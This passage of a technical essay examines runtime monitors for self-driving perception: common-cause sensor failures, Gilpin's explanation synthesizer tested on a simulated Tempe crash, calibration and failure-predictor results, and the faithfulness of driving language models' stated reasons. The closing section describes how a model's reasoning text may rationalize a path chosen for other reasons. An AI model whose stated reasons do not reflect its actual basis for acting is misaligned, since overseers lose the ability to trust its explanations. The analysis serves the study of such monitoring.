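All these comparisons treat agreement as a sign that the modules are healthy. In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several modules wrong at once, and they may still agree. When the camera and lidar both missed the deer, the effect on the monitor was the same whether or not their errors had the same cause.

Suppose two modules each make an error in 1% of cases. If the errors are independent, both modules are wrong in 0.01% of cases (0.01 × 0.01). If instead a tenth of each module's errors come from a cause that affects both, that cause makes them wrong together in 0.1% of cases. The remaining errors, 0.9% for each module, coincide by chance in another 0.008%. The joint error rate is then about 0.11%, nearly 11 times the rate for independent errors.

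Even if engineers removed every independent error, the shared cause would still make both modules wrong in 0.1% of cases. Adding a third module helps only if the shared cause doesn't affect it, and even then the other two may outvote it, as in the last row of the table of distances. When a radar correctly detects a pedestrian whom the camera and lidar both missed, the comparison looks the same as when the radar reports a pedestrian who isn't there.

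Weather is the most obvious cause of errors shared between subsystems. Fog lowers the contrast of camera images and reduces the range of lidar. Training data can also cause shared errors. Antonante and colleagues give the example of two classifiers trained on similar data that assign the same wrong label, an error that comparing them cannot reveal.

Position checks can catch a clock or calibration fault in one sensor but can miss a fault that affects several. If only the lidar's clock is wrong, its objects appear in the wrong place and the checks may detect the error. At a relative speed of 20 m/s, an offset of 125 milliseconds produces an error of 2.5 metres, the tolerance used in the Apollo experiments. If all the sensors take their time from the same faulty clock, their objects shift together and the checks still pass. Similarly, heat can disturb the calibration of both lidar and radar,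 according to studies that Possenti and colleagues review. Apollo also uses the car's estimated position to place the obstacles from all its sensors on one map, so an error in that estimate would move every obstacle by the same amount.

The probabilistic version handles common-cause failures badly. With *d* at 0.9 and *a* at 0.05, its formula gives a check a 9.5% chance of passing if one of the two modules is faulty, but only a 1% chance if both are. In a common-cause failure, the two modules' errors match and the check almost always passes, so the formula counts the pass as strong evidence against the failure that has occurred.

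A diagnostic graph can include prior knowledge about which failures occur together, so engineers could add a link that makes camera and lidar misses more probable in fog. The Apollo experiments used a separate prior probability for each module. To set a joint prior, engineers would need to know how often the modules are wrong together on real roads, and public data are of little help. Possenti and colleagues note that datasets of difficult driving conditions mostly cover weather, with few examples of hardware, calibration, software or combined faults. They have released a toolkit with 94 routines that add such faults to recorded sensor data. Researchers can use it to test how a monitor responds to an anticipated shared cause, but not to estimate how often that cause occurs.

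## Deciding which subsystem to trust when explanations conflict

The simplest way to settle a conflict between two reports is a fixed order of preference. According to the NTSB, Uber's ADS, for example, favored some sensors over others when it tracked an object, and newer detections over older ones. A rule like this is quick, but it ignores why a subsystem reached its conclusion.

Gilpin's architecture, Anomaly Detection through Explanations (ADE), decides which subsystem to trust by examining the reasons each one gives. Each subsystem supplies an explanation in symbolic triples, and an explanation synthesizer tests the reasons in those triples against a ranked list of goals for the car.

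### How the synthesizer works

ADE models the car as vision, lidar and "tactics", which covers braking, steering and power. Gilpin calls these three parts the minimal architecture for explaining the Tempe crash. ADE turns each part's output into a qualitative description. A reasonableness monitor then checks the description against its own commonsense rules and returns a judgment, the reasons for it, and a recommendation such as "discount" or "avoid".

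The synthesizer compares the three results. If they don't conflict, it writes a summary of the scene. If they do, it builds an argument tree of all the reasons it must test for each goal. The comparison only works if the subsystems report on the same thing. If lidar described a pedestrian and tactics described tire pressure, the synthesizer would just list both.

The goals, in order, are passenger safety, perceived safety, passenger comfort, and efficiency. Gilpin describes perceived safety as cautious driving that avoids "ominous" objects, such as something with a big shadow. She implemented only passenger safety, which she considers sufficient for detecting failures that can cause harm, so her tests never used the ranking to resolve a conflict between goals.

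### The definitions of "safe" and "threat"

A passenger is safe if the car keeps the same speed and direction and avoids threatening objects. Gilpin writes this condition in first-order logic, a notation for statements about objects and their properties. In the simplified version below, *s* and *t* are successive moments and *v* is a description of the car's velocity, such as "fast".

Moving(car, *v*, *s*) ∧ Next(*s*, *t*) ∧ Moving(car, *v*, *t*) ∧ ¬∃*x* [Threat(*x*, *s*) ∨ Threat(*x*, *t*)] ⇒ Safe(passenger)

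Threat(*x*, *s*) ⇔ Moving(*x*, *s*) ∧ Near(*x*, car, *s*) ∧ Large(*x*, *s*)

The first formula gives sufficient conditions for safety. The second defines a threat, so an object is a threat if and only if it is moving, near and large.

To test the goal, the program uses backward chaining, which starts from a conclusion and works back to the facts that would support it. Gilpin (2021), in the lecture slides *Explaining Errors in Autonomous Vehicles*, shows some of the rules involved. The process runs as follows:

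1. Start with the goal that the passenger is safe between *s* and *t*.
2. Replace it with the conditions for reaching it: the car made a safe transition, and no object was a threat between *s* and *t*.
3. Break these down in turn. A safe transition means the same *v* at both moments. No threat between *s* and *t* means no threat at *s* and none at *t*.
4. Stop at statements that the program can look up in the data. An object is not a threat at *s* if it is not moving, not near or not large.

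The result is a goal tree, a hierarchy of statements joined by AND and OR. For every object at each moment, at least one of the three "not" statements must be true. If none is, the object counts as a threat and the safety goal fails.

### The simulated crash

Gilpin and her colleagues recreated the Tempe crash in Carla, an open-source driving simulator, and Gilpin analyzed the logs. She reports in her short paper on the system that they repeated the simulation three times to check that the results were consistent.

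Carla couldn't simulate a person walking with a bicycle, so Gilpin added noise to the lidar data by hand to give the detected object the length of a bicycle. She also represented the vision output as labels that alternated between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. The main results from the monitors, with slightly simplified triples, were:

| Subsystem | Judgment | Some of the reasons | Recommendation |
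|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Unreasonable | (labels, inconsistent); (labels, locatedAt, consistent) | Discount |
| Lidar | Reasonable | (object 4, hasSize, large); (object 4, moving, true) | Avoid |
| Tactics | Reasonable | (car, direction, forward); (car, speed, fast) | Proceed |

The only commonsense link the vision monitor found between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object was that all three can be in the same place. It therefore rejected the labels, although their location was consistent. The lidar monitor accepted a large moving object, and the tactics monitor accepted that the car had driven fast and straight for ten seconds.

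The synthesizer then checked the goal tree. None of the three "not" statements held for object 4, so the program added the triple (object 4, IsA, threat). Gilpin calls this a "strong" reason to trust lidar and discount vision. In the final output, the best option is "to veer and slow down", because the car is going too fast to stop suddenly.

Because the reasons form a tree, an engineer can question the verdict. If the lidar's measurement of movement later turns out to be faulty, removing that triple also removes the support for calling the object a threat. The engineer can also use the tree to answer counterfactual queries. For example, the object would still have been a threat if it had kept the label "bicycle" throughout, because the threat rule doesn't use labels, but it would not have been a threat if it had been small. Gilpin suggests that such queries could be useful in an adversarial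 proceeding, but neither of her two evaluations tests them. The answers describe what the synthesizer would have concluded, which matches what the car would have done only if the car acts on the synthesizer's conclusions.

The Tempe example also exposes an ambiguity in how the synthesizer chooses. Gilpin writes that, in general, the synthesizer should discount a subsystem involved in a priority violation. In this example, however, lidar data violate the safety goal and the synthesizer trusts lidar. These are consistent only if the program distinguishes between a subsystem that reveals a danger and one whose behavior creates it. On that reading, the main disagreement was between lidar, which recommended avoiding the object, and tactics, which recommended proceeding. The vision monitor had recommended discounting its own subsystem before the synthesizer ran.

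### The changing labels came from lidar

Gilpin based the simulation on the NTSB's preliminary report from May 2018. That report attributes the changing labels to the driving software as a whole, and she chose to assign them to vision. The NTSB adopted its final report in November 2019, nine months before she submitted her thesis. A table in the final report attributes the labels to a different sensor.

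| | Simulation | Final NTSB table |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the changing labels | Vision | Lidar, after a first label from radar |
| Lidar's account of the object | One large moving object | Unknown object, then vehicle, then alternating labels, then bicycle |
| The object's movement | Moving | Velocity unknown when lidar first detected it; predicted path then alternated between static and the left lane |
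| Radar | Not modeled | First to detect the object, with an estimate of its speed |

If ADE had received the real labels, the lidar monitor would have had the same grounds for rejecting lidar's report as the vision monitor had for rejecting vision's in the simulation. The synthesizer then could not have reached its verdict by trusting lidar over vision. The only report without an objection would have been tactics' recommendation to proceed.

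ADE might still have raised a warning, because Gilpin lets the synthesizer use a detection as evidence even when it discounts the labels. But the rule for treating an object as a threat requires size and movement as well as location.

Movement is the harder of the two to establish, because Uber's lidar data at first gave no velocity for Herzberg. The version of the rules in Gilpin's short paper is written in Prolog, a logic programming language that treats a statement as false if it can't prove it. If the velocity is missing, the program can't prove that the object is moving or that it is a threat, so the "no threats" condition holds. Uber's software made much the same error when it treated an unknown object as static.

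Read literally, the goal tree in the thesis does the opposite. It needs evidence that an object is not moving, not near or not large, so missing data would make the goal fail. This is safer when a large object is in the road, but it would also produce more false alarms. Two versions of the same rule can therefore give different results for the kind of report that Uber's lidar produced.

The demonstration still supports a narrower claim: the car needed a second account of Herzberg's movement, from any sensor, that relabeling couldn't erase. Gilpin's lidar interpreter works directly from the points without needing a label, so a similar program in the Volvo might have kept reporting movement while the labels changed. Radar might have helped too, since it had estimated a speed. The simulation can't show how reliable a second account would have been, because Gilpin edited the decisive lidar input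 by hand.

### Where the safety rules break down

"Veer and slow down" changes both the car's speed and its direction, so carrying out the verdict can break the first condition for passenger safety. If the description of the car's speed changes from "fast" to "slow" from one moment to the next, the program can no longer show that the passenger is safe, even if the car has just braked to avoid someone. An ordinary stop at a red light could have the same effect. In the text of the thesis, Gilpin explains the condition more loosely, as the absence of a large or sudden change. Gentle braking would meet that version of the condition, but an emergency stop would still break it.

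The reason given for the verdict is also wrong, judging by the crash figures that the simulation followed. At 43 mph and 6 seconds from impact, the car would have been about 115 metres away. It could have stopped in that distance without braking suddenly, at a steady deceleration of 1.6 m/s², less than a quarter of what Uber's system allowed. The reason probably came from one of Gilpin's rules for tactics, which is against sudden stops at high speed. That rule considers whether the car is moving fast but not how much distance it has left, so it applies equally to a car with 115 metres and one with 15.

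"Veer" has a similar gap, because the output gives no direction, and Uber's own plan had picked the side Herzberg was walking toward.

The definition of a threat is also a problem. It includes a truck traveling normally in the next lane, which is large, near and moving, even if the truck poses no danger. It excludes an overturned truck across the car's own lane because that truck isn't moving. It also excludes potholes and small objects such as nails, which Gilpin points out can damage tires and cause accidents.

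"Near" has to mean a particular distance, which determines when the warning comes. A threshold of 50 metres would have given the car in Tempe about 2.5 seconds of warning, while 20 metres would have given it about one second, too little time to stop even with full braking.

The size condition matters most for people on foot. Gilpin's descriptions of nuScenes data labeled one pedestrian "small". If the synthesizer used the same scale, it would never classify that pedestrian as a threat, however close they came. In the Tempe simulation, the object was large because she had extended it to the length of a bicycle. She gives no result for a pedestrian without a bicycle, which would be a useful test of the rule.

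The ranking is flawed because it covers only people in the car. In Tempe, the car killed Herzberg, a pedestrian, while its operator was unharmed. The rule recommends avoiding her because it classifies her as a threat to the passenger. This gives the right answer when a collision would be bad for both pedestrian and passenger, but it gives no weight to someone the car could hit without much risk to its occupants. Gilpin's short paper mentions threats to "passenger (or pedestrian) safety", so she may well have intended to include people outside the car, but the list of priorities and the logical rules leave them out.

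She sets the priorities by hand, which she considers straightforward for driving because passenger safety comes first. She writes that when outside factors compete, the problem reduces to the trolley problem, the dilemma over whom to save when someone must be harmed. In the short paper, she adds that she kept the priorities vague on purpose to avoid ethical questions about specific obstacles. That is reasonable for a prototype, but a car needs those questions answered before it can decide how hard to brake for a pedestrian with another vehicle close behind.

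*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2023) also relies on people to set priorities, but connects those priorities to the car's movements. It turns traffic laws and cultural expectations of reasonable driving into prioritized rules, then develops control strategies to satisfy them. A similar method could help determine how much to steer and brake, which "veer and slow down" leaves open. It would still depend on perception for the facts it applies the rules to, so it would not replace a synthesizer.

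### A test with scrambled objects

The other evaluation uses nuScenes, the public collection of recorded drives. People check its labels and bounding boxes by hand, so it contains few errors for a monitor to find. Gilpin therefore added errors to the small version of the dataset, which contains 18,538 annotated objects.

Her program randomly scrambled half the objects in each frame by introducing label errors and size errors. For label errors, it replaced the true label with another, following the distribution of labels in the dataset. For size errors, it added a random amount between zero and two standard deviations of the object's size, so that the wrong size would be close to the true one and not produce, say, a car 20 metres wide.

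The first three columns of figures below are averages over ten runs, and the last two are calculated from them. Each row of the published figures adds up to 100%, so the false positives and false negatives must be percentages of all objects. Half the objects were sound and half were scrambled, so doubling each percentage gives the error rate within its group.

| Method | Correct | False positives | False negatives | Sound objects flagged | Scrambled objects missed |
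|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% | 14.2% | 14.6% |
| One subsystem always preferred | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 6.4% |
| Safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 9.6% | 3.4% |

"No synthesizer" means that the program reports every error that a subsystem's monitor finds. In the second row, Gilpin arbitrarily chose one subsystem and always preferred it, which more than halved the misses but slightly increased the false alarms. The safety priority makes the program more likely to flag threatening objects, and it reduced both misses and false alarms compared with no synthesizer.

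Errors would be far rarer on a road than in this test, so a larger share of the monitor's alarms would be false. Suppose that 1% of objects are wrong and that the error rates in the last row stay the same. Out of 10,000 objects, the monitor would flag about 97 of the 100 wrong ones and 950 of the 9,900 correct ones. Only about 9% of its alarms would be true, compared with 91% in the test. Without the synthesizer, the figure would be about 6%, so the synthesizer would still help, but not nearly enough to make the alarms reliable. One frame in the thesis has 69 labeled objects. At these rates it would produce between six and seven false alarms, and nuScenes has two labeled frames a second.

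This calculation uses an illustrative 1% rather than a measured figure, and the monitor might perform better or worse on real errors than on artificial ones. A developer could also raise the alarm threshold, but the monitor would then miss more errors.

The size errors make the low miss rate rather puzzling. Real cars vary in size, so a car with half a standard deviation added looks like a slightly larger car. If the program drew the amounts evenly from the range, a quarter of the size errors would be no bigger than that. It is hard to see how a size check could catch nearly all of them without also flagging many objects that had no errors. Label errors may have made up most of the test, or the two types may have occurred together, but the thesis doesn't give the mix.

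Gilpin acknowledges that such small errors are hard to separate from noise. She writes that with much larger size errors, both false positives and false negatives would approach zero. This makes sense for false negatives, because larger errors are easier to detect. But larger errors don't change the objects that have no error, so false positives should fall only if she also changed the alarm threshold.

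The results also test only half of her prediction, which was that the synthesizer would detect failures more reliably and explain which subsystem had failed and why. The percentages measure detection. For the explanations, she gives examples, such as a car relabeled as a pedestrian, which the program rejected as too wide and too deep to be one. A synthesizer is meant to identify the failed subsystem, but she does not report how often the program did so correctly.

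The test also could not reproduce the failure in Tempe, where the label kept changing over several seconds. Gilpin inserted errors only into individual frames, because errors lasting through a scene would have required careful object tracking, which was outside the scope of the thesis.

### Replies, later work and other arbiters

Gilpin had also hoped to test ADE on real errors by examining where the leading nuScenes algorithms failed, but most of them were not open source, and she couldn't find a trained model for the dataset's challenges. Her 2021 slides still list real errors as one of three ways to evaluate the system. She also points out in the slides that developers can't ethically collect failure data by driving into dangerous situations, and that realistic failures are hard to simulate.

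Gilpin acknowledges in the short paper that two conflicting explanations may both be reasonable. In Tempe, for instance, a bicycle could plausibly have been traveling along the left lane or crossing the road. She proposes simulating the results of acting on each explanation. Beliefs that lead to dangerous outcomes would lose support, and if nothing resolved the conflict directly, the car would look for the premises with the "least bad" consequences.

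For this to work, the simulation has to test each action under both explanations. Keeping speed is harmless if the bicycle is following the lane but causes a collision if it is crossing. Slowing down prevents that collision, and only delays the car by a few seconds if the bicycle is following the lane. Slowing is therefore the better choice even if the car never finds out which explanation is true. If the simulation tested keeping speed only under the explanation that the bicycle is following the lane, that action would look safe. The risk measure of Antonante and colleagues, described in the previous section, uses a similar comparison when it tests a plan in an alternative scene.

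The synthesizer can also be wrong. Gilpin's remedy is to remove, reorder or add priorities. But the system she built has no equivalent of the higher committee in her analogy, so somebody outside it would have to notice the fault. She also suggests that a car could learn priorities from experience with human feedback, and that passengers might have their own. Personal priorities seem harmless for comfort and route choice, but for safety they would let a passenger decide how much risk the car poses to people outside it.

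Later publications have extended the idea more than they have tested it. *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Gilpin, Penubarthi and Kagal, 2021), a conference paper, presents ADE with results on driving scenarios and data, and leaves other evaluations of errors to future work. *Accountability Layers* (Gilpin, 2023) separates the internal explanations that subsystems use to defend their actions from the system-wide explanation for a person. It proposes extra layers for correcting explanations or recording confidence in them, but contains no new test results. Gilpin's *Publications* page runs to 2026, but none of the later titles suggests another test of the synthesizer.

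*Semi-Automated Synthesis of Driving Rules*, by Ortiz, Gilpin and Cardenas, addresses the burden of writing rules by hand. It partly automates the extraction of commonsense driving rules from driving manuals, mainly to detect attacks on autonomous vehicles. This could give the monitors more rules, but it wouldn't settle how to rank rules that conflict or whose safety the ranking should cover.

A language model could in principle take the synthesizer's place, since it can read conflicting explanations without hand-written rules, but different models may reach opposite verdicts. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compares four models that rated their confidence that a case was anomalous. In one case, three models gave between 5% and 10% and the fourth gave 90%. In another, two gave more than 80% and the other two gave 10% or less, so a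 vote would have been tied. All four gave high ratings in some other cases. These are older models, three of them from 2024, and newer ones may agree more often. But agreement between models trained on similar data would still be weak evidence that they were right.

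## How well perception modules know when they are wrong

An explanation synthesizer could settle conflicts better if each report came with a good estimate of how likely it was to be wrong. Researchers call such an estimate self-assessment or introspection. It would be most useful when modules make the same mistake, as the camera and lidar did when both missed the deer.

### Confidence scores

Detectors give each object a confidence score. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection in unfamiliar conditions, defines a detector as calibrated when its scores match its success rate, so that about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct.

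To measure calibration, engineers group detections with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share of its detections that were correct. The ten detections below are invented.

| Scores | Average score | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.92 | 0.95 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.78, 0.72, 0.66, 0.64 | 0.70 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.45, 0.35 | 0.40 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

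The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each group. Here it is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.12. The ten detections have an average score of 0.74 and seven are correct, so the detector would look almost perfectly calibrated without the groups. The groups show that it is overconfident in its highest-scoring detections, which a planner is most likely to act on.

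A detector can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its scores don't distinguish its mistakes from its correct detections. If it gave every object a score of 0.7 and was right seven times in ten, its ECE would be zero, but its scores would be useless for deciding which objects to doubt.

Scores also become less reliable on unfamiliar input. Many classifiers calculate a raw value for each class and use the softmax formula to convert these values into probabilities that add up to 1. If a sofa in the road produces raw values of 6 for vehicle, 2 for bicycle and 1 for pedestrian, softmax gives "vehicle" a probability of 0.98. Softmax only compares the known classes with one another, so this probability can be high even if the training data contained nothing like a sofa.

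*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) measures this effect in image classifiers. The researchers trained and calibrated one classifier on two kinds of digit images. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was about 1.5% on those kinds but 16% on a third. Engineers can rescale the confidence scores, but the usual techniques need labeled examples from the new conditions, which a car entering an unfamiliar kind of fog doesn't have. Calibration methods don't always transfer between detectors either. In *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), two methods designed for flat images struggled to improve the calibration of three-dimensional detectors on nuScenes.

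An object that the detector misses has no score, so the ECE would still be 0.12 if the scene in the table had also contained two missed pedestrians. Detectors also drop candidates that score below a minimum, so the planner can't distinguish an empty road from one with a pedestrian whose score was just below that minimum.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble consists of several networks that do the same job but differ in, for example, their random starting weights. If they give different answers, the input is probably difficult or unfamiliar. Suppose five networks give an object pedestrian probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.33. This wide spread suggests that the answer depends on random differences in training. If all five networks had given 0.54, the average would be the same but there would be no spread, which would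 suggest that the image is ambiguous.

An ensemble can reveal a missed object if at least one of its networks detects it. But five networks need about five times as much computing as one, and networks trained on the same images can still all fail for the same reason.

Using a network from a different developer doesn't necessarily remove this problem. *Arguing Machines* (2017) compares Tesla's Autopilot with a second steering network. It uses 6,500 occasions when control returned to the driver to test whether disagreement between the two systems identifies difficult situations. The second network learned from recordings of Autopilot's own driving, so it may share some of Autopilot's tendencies.

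### Learning from the detector's past mistakes

Engineers can also train a second model to predict the detector's failures. They run the detector on labeled drives, mark the frames in which it made an error, and train the second model to recognize such frames. On the road, the second model runs without labels.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) presents such a predictor for CenterPoint, a lidar detector that Autoware also uses. The predictor takes the detector's activations, the intermediate numbers that its layers compute, and summarizes each channel by its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version uses two of the earlier layers, which gives 1,920 numbers per frame, and combines four frames covering 1.5 seconds. An earlier lidar paper, *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues,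 2024), found that early layers reveal errors better than the final one, but using them takes more computation.

For TRIM, a frame counts as a failure if the detector misses at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to each side. A detection with the wrong class, or more than 3 metres out of position, also counts as a miss. The test used 6,019 nuScenes frames, of which 15% were failures.

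The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed frame a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. TRIM reached 0.704, compared with 0.686 for the same monitor using only one frame. A monitor that treated a frame as risky when the detector's highest confidence score was low reached 0.436, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because frames with missed objects tend to contain more objects, so their highest confidence score is higher.

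Speed is not the obstacle for TRIM, whose final network takes 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Summarizing the activations takes less than a millisecond on a powerful graphics card. The next table shows the false alarms at different settings, with the last column calculated from the published rates.

| Failed frames caught | Sound frames flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
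| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

An alarm at the last setting is weak evidence of a failure, since 15% of frames are failures anyway. At the first setting, with two frames a second, the monitor would still raise a false alarm about once every two seconds of error-free driving. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as a lightweight supplementary signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

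Predictors for camera detectors have scored higher, although on different data and with different definitions of failure. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) combined activations from four layers, using learned weights. A frame counted as a failure if the detector missed any vehicle or person. On KITTI, which contains street images from Karlsruhe, Germany, AUROC was 0.91 with one detector and 0.84 with another. On BDD100K, a larger and more varied set from the United States, it was 0.80 and 0.72, respectively. The method runs in under a millisecond.

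A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee fewer missed failures at the setting a developer chooses. On KITTI, LFA missed 21% of the failed frames with the detector for which it scored 0.91. A simpler predictor that used only the last layer scored 0.89 and missed 6%.

### When the road no longer resembles the training data

Keser and Knoll trained and tested each predictor on images from the same dataset. In *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) also tested predictors on a dataset not used in training. They counted a frame as failed when the detector's mean average precision fell below 0.5.

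Their predictor sets weak activations to zero and passes the rest to a neural network. They compared it with the method from *Per Frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection* (Rahman, 2021), which uses only the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the activations. The figures are AUROC scores, and BDD is the American dataset.

| Detector and predictor | Trained and tested on BDD | Trained on BDD, tested on KITTI | Trained and tested on KITTI | Trained on KITTI, tested on BDD |
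|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, pruned activations | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| FCOS, simple statistics | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Faster R-CNN, pruned activations | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Faster R-CNN, simple statistics | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| YOLOv8, pruned activations | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| YOLOv8, simple statistics | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

Every predictor got worse on the other dataset, and several did no better than guessing. Some caught every failure only because they flagged nearly every frame. The simple statistics usually held up better and were quicker to prepare, taking about 8 milliseconds per frame compared with 75 for the pruned activations. The predictors then took 0.04 and 3 milliseconds, respectively, on a graphics card.

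Moving between these datasets changes the country, camera and labeling at once, so it is a harsher test than driving from sunshine into rain. A company could also retrain its predictor before entering a new city. The results are still discouraging, because a car most needs to assess itself in conditions its developers didn't anticipate.

One response is to detect unfamiliar input directly. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor that records which neurons near a classifier's output are on or off for each training example the classifier gets right. During driving, the monitor raises a warning if the current pattern differs from every stored pattern in more than a set number of neurons. For example, if the only stored pattern is 10110 and the new one is 10011, they differ in two places, so the monitor warns if the limit is one but not if it is two. With a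 suitable limit, the paper's monitors flagged a significant portion of the classifier's errors with few false alarms. Researchers have applied such methods mostly to classification and less often to object detection, according to the survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024).

A frame's unfamiliarity only roughly predicts whether perception will fail on it. In the TRIM experiments, a monitor that measured how far each frame lay from known error-free frames reached an AUROC of 0.617, well below the trained predictor's 0.704. But such a monitor doesn't need examples of failures, so it can react to conditions in which nobody has recorded a failure.

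### Whether the predictor needs access to the network

Monitors that use only a module's outputs, as Gilpin's do, may lose less than expected by not using its activations. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compared predictors that used a network's activations with predictors that used only information available outside the network.

The first network, LaneSegNet, builds lane maps from camera images. A frame counted as a failure if the mapped lanes were off by more than half a metre on average. A predictor with access to the network's activations predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.780, and one that used only the finished lane map reached 0.825. For the other network, the end-to-end planner VAD, a failure was a planned path with an average error of more than 2 metres. A predictor with access to the activations reached 0.868, and one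 that used the car's own motion, its driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. Adding the activations to the other inputs did not clearly improve prediction for either network.

One objection to the VAD result is that the researchers calculated the error from the same planned path that they gave the predictor. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with failures that the path alone doesn't determine, such as touching the edge of the road, and the activations still didn't clearly improve the predictions. The car's own motion is also unusually informative in nuScenes, the dataset they used, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

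It is still unclear how well perception modules can detect that they have missed an object. The LaneSegNet test left out frames in which no predicted lane matched a real one, and those frames are the closest equivalent to a missed pedestrian. The TRIM experiments did cover missed objects, but the only detector output they tested as a predictor was the highest confidence score. A fairer comparison would also include the number, positions and sizes of the detected objects.

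### The same blind spots

A predictor that depends on activations can only use what the detector's layers respond to. If they barely respond to a person in the dark, the predictor has little information about that person. For example, in one KITTI scene from the camera study by Yatbaz and colleagues, the Faster R-CNN detector missed a cyclist and pedestrians, some of them in dimly lit areas, and the predictor classified the frame as free of errors. A single scene can't show how often this happens, but the car needs the warning most when someone is crossing a dark road.

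Training data can create the same problem. A detector makes fewer errors on images it was trained on, so a predictor trained on the same images would learn from an unrepresentative set of errors. Keser and Knoll avoided this by training LFA on images held out from the detector's training. TRIM was trained and tuned on 700 nuScenes scenes, the size of the dataset's standard training set, so CenterPoint had probably been trained on them too. The effect on TRIM seems to have been small, because CenterPoint failed in 14% of those frames and 15% of the test frames.

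Human labelers also miss objects. In two of LFA's apparent false alarms, the detector had correctly found distant vehicles and a bicycle that were missing from the labels. The predictor's training treats such labels as the truth, so when the labelers and the detector both miss an object, training counts the detector's miss as correct.

The best remedy is to give the predictor a source of information that the detector lacks. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) trained a predictor for a small drone directly on the sensor input, so it didn't depend on the vision system's internal processing. The training signal can also come from another sensor. For example, engineers can fit one robot with an accurate depth sensor, treat every disagreement with the camera's obstacle map as a camera error, and copy the resulting predictor to robots that have only cameras. The predictor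 can still miss errors where the depth sensor was also wrong, but the depth sensor's errors are less likely to match the camera's. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) develops a general theory of such predictors and reports that they learned to predict perception errors on real robots without human labels.

Drivers can supply the signal too. Kuhn and colleagues, whose work Advani and colleagues summarize, predicted when a car's automated driving would disengage. They treated the system as a black box and used either the vehicle's motion and the number of detected objects, or its sequence of planned paths. Disengagements are an independent but noisy signal. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that human supervisors both intervene unnecessarily and fail to intervene when they should. The operator in Tempe took the wheel 0.02 seconds before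 impact, so a predictor trained on disengagements would have treated nearly all of the preceding five seconds as normal driving.

### Combining self-assessment with outside checks

Even a weak self-assessment can help locate a fault. In the earlier invented example, where the only check was between camera and lidar and it failed, the probability that the camera alone was at fault was 29%. Suppose the camera also has a failure predictor as good as TRIM, set to catch half of all failures, and it raises an alarm. At that setting, an alarm is about twice as likely when the camera is wrong as when it is right, so the probability that the camera alone is at fault rises to 46%, slightly above the probability of a false alarm. If the predictor were set to catch 95% of failures, an alarm would raise the probability that the camera alone is at fault to only 34%.

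This calculation assumes that the predictor and the check err independently. If fog causes both to fail, the alarm is weaker evidence than it appears.

A failure predictor can also raise an alarm when comparing sensors would reveal nothing, because only one sensor covers an area or because all the sensors agree. It may also give some advance notice. When Yatbaz and colleagues had TRIM predict failures 1.5 seconds ahead, its AUROC was 0.687, almost as high as for the current frame. Part of that score may reflect errors that were already present and continued.

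Such an alarm is of limited use to the car because TRIM and LFA judge whole frames and don't identify the missing object. In Herzberg's case, the software labeled a pedestrian as a bicycle. That error would have met TRIM's definition of failure once she was within 50 metres of the car, when it still had room to stop. But a correct alarm would have indicated only that something in the corridor ahead was missing, misplaced or mislabeled, whereas comparing her recorded positions with her predicted path would have singled her out.

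## Whether the reasons a driving language model states are its real reasons

Driving language models seem to offer more than a simple alarm, because they describe the scene in words as well as planning a path. A model might write "A person is crossing from the left, so slow down" and then plan a path that slows the car. Another subsystem could use lidar to check whether a person is there. It is much harder to check whether that person is the reason the car is slowing.

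### How a model produces a sentence and a path

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents one such model. It converts camera images and the car's recent motion into tokens, and a language model then writes a short reasoning text. A second network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them in steps into accelerations and curvatures, which give the car's path for about the next six seconds. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the later Alpamayo-1.5, the action expert draws on the language model's internal values for the whole sequence. These cover the images and motion history as well as the reasoning, so the design does not force the action expert to use the text.

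The text and the path could be related in three ways:

- **Causal chain:** the model writes that it should slow down, and the path slows because of what it wrote.
- **Common source:** the model detects a person crossing, and this leads separately to the sentence and to the slower path.
- **Rationalization:** the path slows for another reason, perhaps because the car was already slowing, and the text gives a reason that a human driver might have had.

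The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that some designs produce the text and the trajectory from shared visual features, so the text may explain the action after the fact.

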